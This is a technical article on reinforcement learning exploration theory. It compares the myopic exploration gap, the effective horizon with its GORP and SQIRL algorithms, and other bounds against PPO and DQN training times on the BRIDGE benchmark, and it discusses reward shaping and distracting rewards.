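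A short covering length is sufficient but far from necessary. In the binary tree, a random agent needs about 36,000 episodes for an even chance of seeing every leaf when there are 13 levels, and about 590 million when there are 26. But under the path reward, 1/α² only quadruples, because the agent doesn't have to visit the rest of the tree. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same criticism of covering length, using a tree that rewards every correct action. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) proves a new guarantee for agents that learn from their own current behaviour, but its measure of exploration time also requires visits to every state, which the paper lists as a deficiency.

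The other property is a small *action variation*, meaning that the agent's choice of action has little influence on where it goes next. Dann and colleagues define it as the smallest number δ such that no action makes any next state more than δ times as likely as another action does. The radius is then at most $A\delta^H/\varepsilon$. With H = 13, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 105 for δ = 1 + 1/13 and about 330,000 for δ = 2. In a deterministic grid, δ is infinite because one action always reaches a square that another action never reaches.

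If δ is exactly 1, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, meaning that actions affect only the immediate reward. An example is a website that chooses an article for each visitor, if that choice doesn't influence who visits next. In a contextual bandit, the radius is at most A/ε, here 40, for any number of steps. A distracting reward cannot keep the agent from reaching a situation, because the agent faces the same situations whatever it chooses.

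### The remote-distraction objection

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the gap exaggerates the danger of distractions. In their example, the correct action gives a reward of 1 at each of H steps, so the best policy earns H, while a separate route earns H − 1. The task is easy because an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. But Dann and colleagues' analysis cannot rule out that the agent will at some point settle on the other route. The only policy that earns more than that route differs from it at every step, so 1/α² is on the order of $A^H$. The guarantee is then no better than in the worst case, no matter how distant the distraction is.

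The agent can be very unlikely to end up there. Suppose H is 13, there are four actions, the other route gives a reward only at its last step, and any wrong action leads to a dead end. An untrained agent with ε = 0.1 learns the correct route one reward at a time, in at most about 87 episodes on average. The chance that it finds the other route first is less than one in a million. The theorem covers every policy the agent might hold, including those it will almost certainly never hold. In principle, one could apply it to a smaller set of policies, but only after proving that the agent stays within that set.

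Even an agent that had settled on the other route would switch to the correct one within about 3,100 episodes on average, whereas the guarantee has to allow for a radius of up to 40¹³, or about 7 × 10²⁰. The agent's noise produces the first correct action about once in 40 episodes. From there, each further correct action gives an immediate reward, which the agent stores and uses the next time it comes that way. It can therefore learn the correct route in pieces while its usual policy stays the same. The gap doesn't reflect this progress because it includes only improvements in the return from the start of the episode, which doesn't rise until the agent has learned the whole route.

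The objection is right about this task, but distracting breadcrumbs can still do harm. The agent soon finds their trail, whereas it learns nothing from heading towards the goal unless it reaches it. Distractions are most harmful when they are easy to find and the better route gives no signal until the end.

Laidlaw and colleagues also note that α is hard to calculate for a given environment, and they left it out of their comparison of theoretical bounds on 155 benchmark tasks. The calculation is manageable for a single policy in a small tabular environment. If π′ may choose its actions at random, finding the best π′ for a given c is a linear programme. Finding the smallest gap over all the policies an agent might hold is harder. Dann and colleagues call the exact value challenging to determine and mostly work with bounds. The gap is therefore more useful for comparing a few specific situations,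 such as before and after the agent has learned to collect a distracting reward, than for scoring a whole environment.

More recent theory covers when an agent can do without exploration. Civitavecchia and Papini (2025), in *Exploration-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that a purely greedy agent can learn well if its features are diverse enough. Saravanan and Salla (2026), in *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?*, attribute failure in other cases to what they call a *decoy*, an alternative environment that would produce exactly the same data under the agent's current policy but in which that policy would be optimal. In an example with two steps and two actions, a decoy makes the greedy agent lose at least half a unit of return in every episode, forever. If no suboptimal policy has a decoy, and under some further technical conditions, regret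 grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes.

Decoys are easy to find in the grid worlds. An agent that follows the distracting trail and never reaches the goal would see the same data if the goal didn't exist. With a table, this problem is almost universal, because the value of one action contains no information about the others. Random noise eventually rules out every decoy, and the exploration radius indicates how long that takes. Saravanan and Salla don't use the gap, but their definition suggests asking whether everything the agent has seen so far under a reward design could have come from a task in which its current behaviour is optimal.

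### Training on many tasks at once

Xu and colleagues extend the gap to agents that share policies between tasks, as in the hallway with goals at different distances. Before each episode, their agent picks one of its noisy policies at random, from any task. The multitask gap is the largest gap in any of the tasks under this mixture of policies. With M tasks, the agent uses each policy in one episode out of M on average, so in the worst case 1/α² is M times as large as for a single task.

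The benefit can be much greater than this drawback. Xu and colleagues consider a set with one task for each state and time step, where each task rewards the agent only for being in that state at that time. If every state is reasonably easy to reach and ε shrinks suitably over the episode, 1/α² grows only in proportion to A × M × H. For a hallway with 14 squares, two actions and 13 moves, that product is about 4,700. With a single distant goal and ε = 0.1, an agent that always walks the wrong way has a 1/α² of at least 8 × 10¹⁶. The designer doesn't need to know the way to the goal, as they would to place breadcrumbs. But the agent has to train on up to 182 tasks, and the designer must be able to set a goal anywhere.

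*Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to robot control. Its agent explores a new task using policies from related tasks and keeps to each exploratory choice for a random, sometimes long, period. It also adjusts its exploration based on its success rate on each task.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of task choice on a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross stumps. They trained it with PPO on low, medium or high stumps, then counted how many of 121 different courses it mastered. The averages over ten runs were 28.1 for low stumps, 41.6 for medium and 11.5 for high. An established algorithm for choosing training tasks automatically also tended to choose medium heights. These results fit the theory that a good training task produces behaviour useful for exploring other tasks. But Xu and colleagues didn't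 measure the gap, and each group trained on a narrow range of heights. A simpler explanation is that the robot learns too little from low stumps and gets stuck at high ones before it can earn much reward.

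## Calculating difficulty from random play: the effective horizon

The myopic exploration gap describes a policy, so it changes as the agent learns. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure that depends only on the task. Suppose an agent tries every action many times, each time playing at random afterward until the episode ends. If the best action has the highest average return, the agent can find it without any planning.

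This works in the nine-square grid. Random play fails in 98% of episodes there, but its average return is still higher after the good first moves (3/64 for right and down) than after the bad ones (zero for up and left). Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these averages exactly for their 155 benchmark tasks, which include short versions of Atari games. In about two thirds of the tasks, an agent that always takes the action with the highest average is optimal.

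All 155 tasks are deterministic, meaning the same actions always have the same result. T is the number of steps in an episode, and H is the effective horizon.

### The GORP algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the idea into a learning algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two settings. The first, k, is the number of moves for which it tries every possibility. The second, m, is the number of *rollouts*, or randomly played continuations, that it uses to judge each possibility. GORP builds a plan one action at a time:

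1. Start at step i = 1 with an empty plan.
2. List every sequence of k actions that the agent could take from step i. With A actions, there are $A^k$ of them.
3. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each one, follow the plan up to step i − 1, take the k actions, and then play at random until the end.
4. Average the rewards from step i onwards over these m episodes.
5. Add the first action of the sequence with the highest average to the plan.
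6. Move on to the next step, and stop when the plan has T actions.

Each of the T rounds takes $A^k m$ episodes of T steps, so GORP needs $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total.

In the nine-square grid, where A and T are both 4, GORP with random tie-breaking finds a way to the goal 52% of the time when k = 1 and m = 5, using 80 episodes. Lowering m to 4 reduces the success rate to 45%. With k = 2, one rollout per sequence is enough for a 52% success rate, and the total falls to 64 episodes.

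GORP is easy to analyse because what it has learned about later steps never affects how it explores them. Its success depends only on whether some averages over independent random episodes are in the right order. It isn't especially efficient, though, because it discards its data after every round. By comparison, an agent that moves at random and remembers its first success needs about 43 episodes on average.

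### Lookahead and rollouts in one number

When one-step comparisons fail, looking further ahead may help. Let $Q^1$ be the Q-function of the random policy, and define

$$Q^{i+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^{i}(s',a'),$$

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward. $Q^k(s,a)$ is then the expected return if the agent takes action a, chooses the next k − 1 actions as well as possible and plays at random after that. Laidlaw and colleagues call a task *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^k$ is optimal. (QVI stands for Q-value iteration, the operation in the formula.) Every task is T-QVI-solvable, because lookahead to the end of the episode leaves nothing to chance.

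A small k is not enough to make a task easy, since the differences between the averages may be too small to detect without millions of rollouts. The effective horizon therefore includes both. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time, then

$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k \quad\text{and}\quad H = \min_k H_k.$$

The logarithm converts rollouts into steps of lookahead, because using A times as many rollouts requires as much sampling as looking one step further ahead. Both add 1 to $H_k$. With the best choice of k and m, GORP needs $T^2A^H$ steps. In the nine-square grid, $H_1$ is 1 + log₄ 5, or 2.16, and $H_2$ is 2. Looking further ahead requires more sampling, so H is 2, half the actual horizon.

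H can never exceed T, because GORP with k = T and m = 1 simply tries every possible episode.

### Estimating the number of rollouts

To find H without running GORP, one needs to know how many rollouts it takes to tell two actions apart. If rewards are never negative, the return from a state lies between 0 and $V^*$, the most that any policy can earn from there. A quantity in this range with mean Q has a variance of at most $Q V^*$. Telling apart two averages that differ by Δ takes a number of samples roughly proportional to the variance divided by Δ². For a k-QVI-solvable task, this leads to the bound

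$$H_k \le k + \max \log_A \frac{Q^k\, V^*}{(\Delta^k)^2} + \log_A\!\big(6 \ln(2TA^k)\big).$$

Here $\Delta^k$ is the difference between the highest and next-highest values of $Q^k$ in a given state. The maximum covers all actions in all states that an optimal policy can visit. The last term accounts for the many comparisons that must all be correct. With $k = 1$, four actions and 13 steps, it adds 2.4.

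Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to three artificial tasks and an Atari game. The numbers below for the artificial tasks are for four actions and 13 steps. In all three tasks, a wrong move rules out any further reward.

**One rewarded sequence.** If only one sequence of 13 actions earns a reward of 1, random play after the right first action succeeds with probability 4⁻¹². Q and Δ both equal this probability and V* is 1, so the fraction is 4¹². Without the last term, the bound is 1 + 12 = 13, the full horizon.

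If every correct action immediately earns a reward of 1, the right first action is worth about 1.33 under random play and a wrong one is worth 0. V* is 13, so the fraction is now only 9.75, and the full bound is about 5. The right action always returns at least 1 and a wrong one always returns 0, so one rollout per action is enough. The actual H is therefore exactly 1, and GORP needs 52 episodes.

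**The same rewards, given at the end.** The agent now receives nothing until the last step, when it gets 1 for every correct action it took before its first mistake. The averages for the first step don't change. At later steps, each average also includes the reward for earlier correct actions, but this adds the same amount for every action, so their order doesn't change and H is still 1.

The first and third tasks both give a single reward at the end, but GORP needs about 4¹², or 17 million, times as many episodes for the first because only the third gives partial credit. In the third task, a random continuation after a correct first action earns at least one point, so the agent can identify that action as good even if every later action is wrong. A designer can therefore make a sparse task easier by grading the final result more finely instead of adding rewards along the way. For example,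 a robot that has to fit 13 parts in order could get a point at the end for each part it fitted correctly.

Intermediate rewards only help if random play earns some of them. If the first reward requires ten correct moves, the agent has to find those ten moves by chance. Algorithms also differ in how well they handle delayed rewards. GORP credits each action with all the reward that follows it, whereas ordinary Q-learning may need many more episodes when the reward comes late.

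Other measures don't capture the similarity between immediate and delayed credit. Laidlaw and colleagues compare H with an *effective planning window*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. The window is one step if each correct action is rewarded immediately and 13 if the same rewards come at the end. H is smaller than this window in 82% of the benchmark tasks.

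In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The benchmark version has three actions and lasts 50 steps, or 25 seconds. Random play ranks the actions correctly, and the bound gives H ≤ 10.2. A finer calculation reduces this to 8.1, which corresponds to 18 million steps of experience, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case for a task of this length. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

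Episode length is a poor predictor of H here. The finer bound rises only from 4.3 in the 10-step version of Freeway to 9.1 in the 70-step version. At 100 steps, the bound jumps to 55.4 and the necessary lookahead rises from one step to 39, but at 200 steps the bound falls to 30.3 and the lookahead to three. Since these versions differ only in their time limit, the designer's choice of limit can determine whether random play gives useful information.

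Breadcrumbs reduce H. Suppose the task with one rewarded sequence also gives a small reward after every third correct action. GORP with k = 3 and m = 1 always tries the sequence that leads to the next breadcrumb, and sequences with a wrong first move earn nothing. H is therefore at most 3, and 832 episodes are enough. Laidlaw and colleagues use trees with evenly spaced rewards to prove that the number of steps must sometimes grow exponentially with H. For any learning algorithm, including one that explores strategically, some task with effective horizon H requires on the order of $T^2A^H/H$ steps.

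### Tasks with a single goal

Many sparse tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and no other reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that all such tasks are 1-QVI-solvable if they are deterministic and the reward doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. If the goal is still reachable after an action, random play from there sometimes succeeds, so the action's average return is above zero; otherwise it is exactly zero. Any action with a positive average is therefore optimal, and GORP needs only one successful rollout at each step to find one.

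How long it waits for one depends on p, the lowest probability with which random play reaches the goal after any action that leaves it within reach. The bound is

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}.$$

One example is a small room from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it has 100 steps to reach the opposite corner. Here p is about 0.00137, or 1/729, which gives H ≤ 8.52. A more careful calculation gives H < 1.64, which corresponds to two rollouts per action. The first bound works out to about 116 million steps of experience, and the second to about 60,000.

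The first bound is so loose because p describes the worst possible situation. The value 1/729 is the chance of making six particular moves in a row, which the agent would need to do if, for example, it were facing a wall in the far corner with six moves left. With 100 steps available, GORP is very unlikely to end up in that situation. The more careful calculation works backwards from the last step and weights each state by how likely GORP is to reach it.

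A goal task can still be extremely hard. In a MiniGrid task with six connected rooms and six actions, one step of lookahead is enough in principle, because random play would rank the actions correctly given enough rollouts. But the bound on H is 24.8, which corresponds to about 2 × 10²³ steps, too many to run in practice.

The same problem arises with language models. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting greedily on random-play values is optimal in a deterministic tree where the only reward is for a correct final result. This is a special case of the result for goal tasks, and it fits a model that writes the solution to a maths problem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, random play produces a particular ten-token answer with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The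 method derived from the theorem therefore builds its Q-values from a pretrained model's own parameters, which already make sensible text more likely. It improved first-attempt accuracy on three sets of competition problems by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that a model could learn from uniformly random text.

### A small reward for the wrong first move

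A single added reward can make random play misleading. Suppose the wrong first action gives a reward of r and rules out reaching the goal, which is worth 1. After the right first action, random play reaches the goal with probability p. The average returns are then r and p, so a one-step comparison chooses the wrong action whenever r is greater than p. In the nine-square grid, p is 3/64, or about 0.047. A reward of 0.05 for bumping into the top wall on the first move would be enough to make the agent choose that move.

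Laidlaw and colleagues use a reward of this kind to prove that some tasks require lookahead to the end of the episode. In their example, the wrong first action gives a reward of ¾, and only one sequence of actions leads to the goal. Until the lookahead covers the whole episode, the estimated value of the right first action is at most ½.

Even a smaller reward of r = 0.1 increases the necessary lookahead from one step to ten in a task with two actions, 13 steps and a single path to the goal. After the right first action, the next 12 random choices must all be right, so p is 1/4,096. Each further step of lookahead replaces a random choice with the best one and doubles this value. With nine steps of lookahead, the right action is worth 1/16, or about 0.063, which is less than r. With ten steps, it is worth 0.125, which is more than r.

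Surprisingly, the added reward hardly changes the total work. Without it, the fewest episodes GORP needs is 46,592, at k = 9 and m = 7. With it, the fewest is 53,248, or 14% more, at k = 12 and m = 1. H rises only from 11.8 to 12. The task already required nearly exhaustive search, so a distraction could not make it much harder for GORP.

The same reward matters more if random play sometimes succeeds. Suppose that only the first choice and the last four, out of 13, affect the outcome, so p is 1/16. Without the added reward, GORP needs one step of lookahead and seven rollouts per action, or 182 episodes. But a reward of 0.1 exceeds 1/16, and lookahead doesn't raise the value of the right action until it reaches the first of the last four choices, at step ten. Trying all 1,024 ten-step sequences in each round takes 13,312 episodes, even with one rollout each.

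GORP can avoid most of this increase with luck. With k = 3 and m = 3, one success in three rollouts gives an average of 0.33, which is higher than the distraction's 0.1. GORP then finds the goal about half the time with 312 episodes, and H rises from 3.8 to 4.6. More rollouts would eventually make GORP do worse, because the averages would settle near 1/16 and it would choose the distraction. Relying on a lucky episode is reasonable in a deterministic task, since the agent can repeat it exactly. The number of episodes still grows by 71%, compared with 14% on the single path. A badly placed reward can make a manageable task hard if random play already reaches the goal occasionally, so it is worth checking how often random play succeeds before adding a reward.

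These figures don't account for the trap described by Dann and colleagues. In a grid with four actions and 13 steps, H cannot exceed 13 whatever the rewards are, so GORP never needs more than 872 million episodes. An ε-greedy agent that has learned to follow a distracting trail may need 6.7 × 10²⁰ episodes. GORP avoids the trap because it plays at random on all the steps it hasn't yet planned, whereas most agents explore around the policy they have learned so far. Laidlaw and colleagues prove similar guarantees for two variants of GORP that are closer to PPO and DQN, but these also use a fixed exploration policy on the steps still to be learned. A low effective horizon therefore indicates that random play contains the information an agent needs, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep exploring widely enough to collect it.

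### Tasks with random outcomes

GORP's plan is a fixed list of actions, which is of little use if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extend the approach to such tasks with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). An agent in a random environment may never see the same state twice, so SQIRL cannot average over repeated visits. Instead, it trains a function, such as a neural network, to predict returns from states and actions. For each step i, it does the following:

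1. Play m episodes, using the policies already learned for the steps before i and random actions from step i onwards.
2. Train the function to predict the return from step i + k − 1 to the end, given the state and action at that step. This estimates $Q^1$.
3. Work back to step i. At each step, train the function to predict the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. After k − 1 rounds, this gives an estimate of $Q^k$ at step i.
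4. At step i, always choose the action with the highest estimate from now on.

The resulting policy can react to whatever state the agent reaches. As in GORP, exploration and learning remain separate, because the agent plays at random on every step it hasn't yet learned.

The definition of H relies on GORP, so random tasks need a new one. For a k-QVI-solvable task, Laidlaw and colleagues define the *stochastic effective horizon* as

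$$\bar H = \min_k \bar H_k, \qquad \bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

after scaling rewards so that no episode returns more than 1. Here $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best values of $Q^k$ in any state at any step. If the task isn't k-QVI-solvable, $\bar H_k$ is infinite. For a deterministic task, $\bar H$ is an upper bound on H, apart from a small logarithmic term.

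This version doesn't count on lucky successes. When outcomes are random, one good episode may be a fluke that the agent cannot repeat, so the estimates have to be accurate. Distractions then weigh more heavily, as the two 13-step examples show:

| Task | Reward for the wrong first move | H | H̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| single path | none | 11.8 | 13 |
| single path | 0.1 | 12 | 13.3 |
| only five choices matter | none | 3.8 | 9 |
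| only five choices matter | 0.1 | 4.6 | 13.3 |

With two actions, raising the effective horizon from 9 to 13.3 multiplies the estimated number of samples needed by about 20, while raising it from 13 to 13.3 increases that number by only 23%. In the five-choice task, the distraction removes the whole advantage of having fewer choices that matter.

$\bar H$ also overstates the difficulty of sparse rewards. In a goal task, a success with probability p takes about 1/p rollouts to observe, but the formula uses 1/p². This is why the five-choice task without a distraction has an $\bar H$ of 9 although GORP needs only seven rollouts per action. $\bar H$ is therefore safer for comparing reward designs than for predicting the number of episodes.

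For a table with S states, SQIRL needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{k\,T^3 S A^{\bar H_k + 1}}{\eta}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within η of the best possible return. Strategic exploration needs only about $TSA/\eta^2$. The advantage of SQIRL's guarantee is that it also covers more complicated functions, including neural networks, at the price of an extra factor of up to about $5^k$. It requires that the function can represent the relevant Q-values and that its predictions become accurate on new data of the same kind as the training data. Guarantees for strategic exploration usually require a much more restrictive structure.

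To test SQIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues made the 155 benchmark tasks random by adding *sticky actions*. At each step, the environment had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of these tasks, a policy that was greedy on random-play values covered at least 95% of the gap between the lowest possible return and the best return. Each algorithm had five million steps to match the best return. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that neither solved. In full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both in three of six games and lower than both in two.

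The comparison somewhat favours SQIRL, because the researchers searched for the best k and m separately for each of the 155 tasks. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding PPO and DQN rather than as a replacement. For that purpose, it is impressive that an algorithm that explores only by random play and looks at most five steps ahead can do much of what PPO and DQN do.

In the Atari game Breakout with sticky actions, however, SQIRL found the best policy when episodes lasted 30 steps but failed at 40 steps and beyond. PPO still succeeded with 200-step episodes, after 3.7 million steps of training. One likely reason is that PPO keeps exploring from the situations its improved policy reaches, while SQIRL has to judge an early move by what happens when every later move is random.

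## How well the measures predict real training runs

Most of the tasks so far have been small enough to work out by hand. Checking the measures against real training is harder, because calculating the effective horizon requires exact values for random play, which depend on a complete list of the task's states. For many popular benchmarks, even the number of states was unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, the dataset of their 155 benchmark tasks.

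### The BRIDGE dataset

BRIDGE consists of 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a collection of games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid. For each task, a program started from the first state, tried every action in every state it found, and stored the resulting state and reward. The tasks have from tens to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and 10 to 200 steps. The largest took about five days to list and analyse.

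The researchers had to cut the games short to keep the lists manageable. In most Atari tasks, the agent chooses two actions per second, so a 10-step episode covers five seconds of play. Many tasks are also versions of the same game with different time limits. Freeway, Breakout, Atlantis and Pong account for 28 of the 67 Atari tasks, so BRIDGE's 155 tasks provide less evidence than 155 unrelated tasks would.

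The researchers trained PPO and DQN on every task for up to five million steps and recorded when each algorithm first found an optimal policy. They ran each of two settings five times, took the median for each setting, and kept the better setting. PPO solved 95 tasks and DQN solved 117, where solving a task meant matching the best possible return exactly.

The simplest prediction uses only whether an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest random-play value:

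| Greedy on random-play values | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | 80 | 24 |
| not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting that PPO succeeds if a task has the property and fails otherwise is correct for 75% of the tasks, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

In some of the 24 tasks where PPO failed despite the property, random play ranks the actions correctly, but the differences are too small to detect. Two examples are the MiniGrid task with six connected rooms and a 15-step version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In the Montezuma's Revenge task, the effective horizon corresponds to about four trillion steps of experience, and neither PPO nor DQN earned any reward. In the 15 tasks that PPO solved without the property, looking further ahead makes up for the misleading one-step comparison.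 Three steps of lookahead are enough in Road Runner, while a ten-step level of the Procgen game StarPilot needs seven.

### Five bounds compared

Laidlaw and colleagues compared five theoretical bounds as predictors of how long training will take, which a yes-or-no property cannot predict. Each bound gives a number of steps.

The bound most similar to the effective-horizon bound uses the *effective planning window*, W, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. W is calculated in the same way as the lookahead k in the effective horizon, except that $Q^1(s,a)$ is the immediate reward instead of the average return of random play. An algorithm that tries every sequence of W actions at each step needs $T^2A^W$ steps of experience.

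In the 50-step version of Freeway, W is 44, which gives a bound of 2.5 × 10²⁴ steps. The effective horizon gives a bound of 18 million steps. PPO needed 329,000 steps and DQN needed 40,000.

Of the other three bounds, one assumes the worst case, in which the agent has to try half of all possible episodes, and another uses the covering length L. The third is a guarantee that R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. R-MAX is an algorithm that explores strategically by assuming that every untried action gives the highest possible reward.

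The table compares the bounds with the actual training times. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound puts the solved tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The median ratio is the typical factor by which the bound differs from the actual number of steps, in either direction. Accuracy is the share of all tasks for which the bound correctly predicts success or failure, using the best possible cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a lower bound than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Each cell lists the PPO figure, then the DQN figure.

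| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median ratio | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ / 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.67 |
| covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ / 4 × 10⁶ | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| strategic exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
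| effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| GORP's actual training time | 0.79 / 0.65 | 7.3 / 11 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| the other algorithm's training time | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

The effective horizon is the best measure for ranking tasks by training time. It predicts their order about as well as PPO's training times predict the order of DQN's, even though calculating it involves no neural network. Its estimates of the training times themselves are still rough, and half of those for PPO are off by a factor of more than 31. The bound for strategic exploration is typically slightly closer, but it ranks the tasks poorly. It also doesn't depend on the rewards, so it can't help anyone choose between two reward designs.

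The effective horizon has a smaller advantage in predicting whether DQN will succeed at all. Its predictions are correct for 86% of tasks, compared with 85% for both the planning window and the covering length. Always predicting success would be correct for 75%. For PPO, the effective horizon is 11 percentage points more accurate than the planning window. All these accuracies are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same tasks they used to measure its accuracy.

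The comparison doesn't include the myopic exploration gap, so it is no evidence for or against that measure.

### The reward-shaping test

All of this concerns differences between tasks. A reward designer has one task and wants to know what will happen if its rewards change. For this, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks with added rewards. They gave each state a number, called its potential, and added the change in potential to the reward at every step. They used three potentials:

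- **Distance:** minus the number of moves to the nearest goal, ignoring any obstacles.
- **Doors:** the number of open doors.
- **Objects:** the number of objects, such as keys, that the agent has picked up at least once.

They used each potential wherever it applied and combined the door and object potentials in tasks that had both. Then they trained PPO and DQN on the new versions of the tasks and compared the change in training time with the change in each bound. The added rewards affect the effective horizon only because they don't cancel out by the end of an episode.

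| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median ratio, PPO | Median ratio, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 12 |
| planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 12 |
| the other three bounds | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The effective horizon correlates better with the change for PPO, but the planning window correlates much better for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the planning window captures some of the effect on DQN but emphasise that the effective horizon does well for both algorithms. A correlation of 0.35 is weak support for that claim. Even if all 77 versions were included and independent, its margin of error would be about ±0.2.

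The difference between the algorithms may come from how they learn. Like ordinary Q-learning, DQN is slow to credit early decisions with a delayed reward, whereas PPO learns from rewards over a longer stretch of play. The planning window measures how soon the rewards distinguish good actions from bad ones, which should affect DQN more. This explanation is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

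The other three bounds, shown in the last row of the table, don't depend on rewards, so they always predict no change. Their median ratio for PPO is 1.3, which means that in half of the comparisons the added rewards changed PPO's training time by a factor of less than 1.3. Assuming that shaping makes no difference would therefore typically have given a better estimate of the size of the change than either measure. The measures contain some information about which additions help more than others, but they don't reliably predict how much each one helps.

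The changes look so small partly because the researchers included a comparison only if the algorithm solved both the original and the shaped version, since they needed both training times to calculate a ratio. This excludes every case in which shaping turned failure into success or success into failure, and those are the cases a designer cares about most. For instance, PPO never solved the original six-room task, so no shaped version of it could count for PPO, even if the added rewards made it easy. It would have been useful to test whether the measures predict these changes too.

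The potentials were also all meant to help. Distance can mislead an agent when a wall blocks the direct route, but none of the versions had a trail of rewards designed to lead the agent away from the goal. The experiment therefore tests whether the measures can rank sensible additions, but provides little evidence about whether a designer could use the measures to detect a distracting reward.

The training runs and the calculations used slightly different objectives. PPO and DQN did much worse in MiniGrid without a discount factor, so the researchers trained them there with γ = 0.99 but calculated the added rewards without discounting.

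### Skills that carry over, and longer games

The effective horizon treats every step as a separate learning problem. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, which can make a task much easier than the calculation implies.

The clearest example is the 30-step version of Pong, which covers 15 seconds of play. The effective horizon gives an estimate of about five billion steps, but PPO needed 141,000 and DQN 97,000. GORP has to work out each hit separately, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO and DQN learn to hit the ball and then reuse that skill in later rounds.

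Generalisation probably doesn't explain the whole error. GORP solved this task in 84 million steps, so the bound was about 55 times too high even for the algorithm it describes. GORP needed about 600 times as many steps as PPO, and generalisation could explain this second factor.

The measures also err in the other direction. In a 10-step version of the Atari game Video Pinball, GORP found an optimal policy after 56,000 steps and DQN after 1.6 million. After five million steps, PPO was still earning only 3,000 of a possible 4,100 points. Random play evidently provided enough information to solve the task, but PPO settled on a worse policy. This is consistent with PPO getting stuck because it explores around its current policy, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

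It is also unclear how well the results carry over to longer tasks. No one can list all the states of a full-length Atari game, so Laidlaw and colleagues used GORP as a stand-in for the effective horizon. They ran it on seven games with up to 27,000 steps per episode, looking one step ahead and adjusting the number of rollouts for each game. After 50 million steps of training, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more. These results make it plausible that random play remains informative in long games, but they don't test any prediction about training time. The games were also deterministic, so GORP could succeed by memorising a single sequence of actions.

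### Related work by other researchers

In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) reach a similar idea from a different starting point. They study policies that use a predictive model to find which action is likely, given that the episode ends in success, and then take that action. The prediction assumes that later actions will follow the model's original action probabilities, but the agent will choose those actions by conditioning on success too. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch *incoherence*.

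One example is a mountain race with two trails. The forest trail leads to a reward of 1 with probability ¾, whatever the runner does later. The ridge trail forks into one branch that always earns the reward and another that ends in a chasm. A runner who chooses randomly at the fork succeeds only half the time, so an agent that acts greedily on random-play values takes the forest trail. With one more step of lookahead, the agent takes the ridge trail and the branch that always succeeds.

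Retraining the model on its own behaviour also fixes the problem. If the model starts out choosing at random, it takes the ridge 40% of the time after one round of conditioning on success, 47% after two rounds and 54% after three. After the first round it always chooses correctly at the fork, so the ridge is worth 1 in the second round. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this process approaches an optimal policy if the original model gives every action a nonzero probability. A similar process may help PPO solve tasks in which random play is misleading.

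One experiment compared incoherence with the effective horizon on 140 small random tasks with 4 to 122 states. Incoherence correlated at 0.40 with how often the greedy action under random play differed from the optimal one, and at 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak. The experiment included no PPO or DQN runs, so it connects two theoretical ideas but doesn't independently confirm that either predicts training time.

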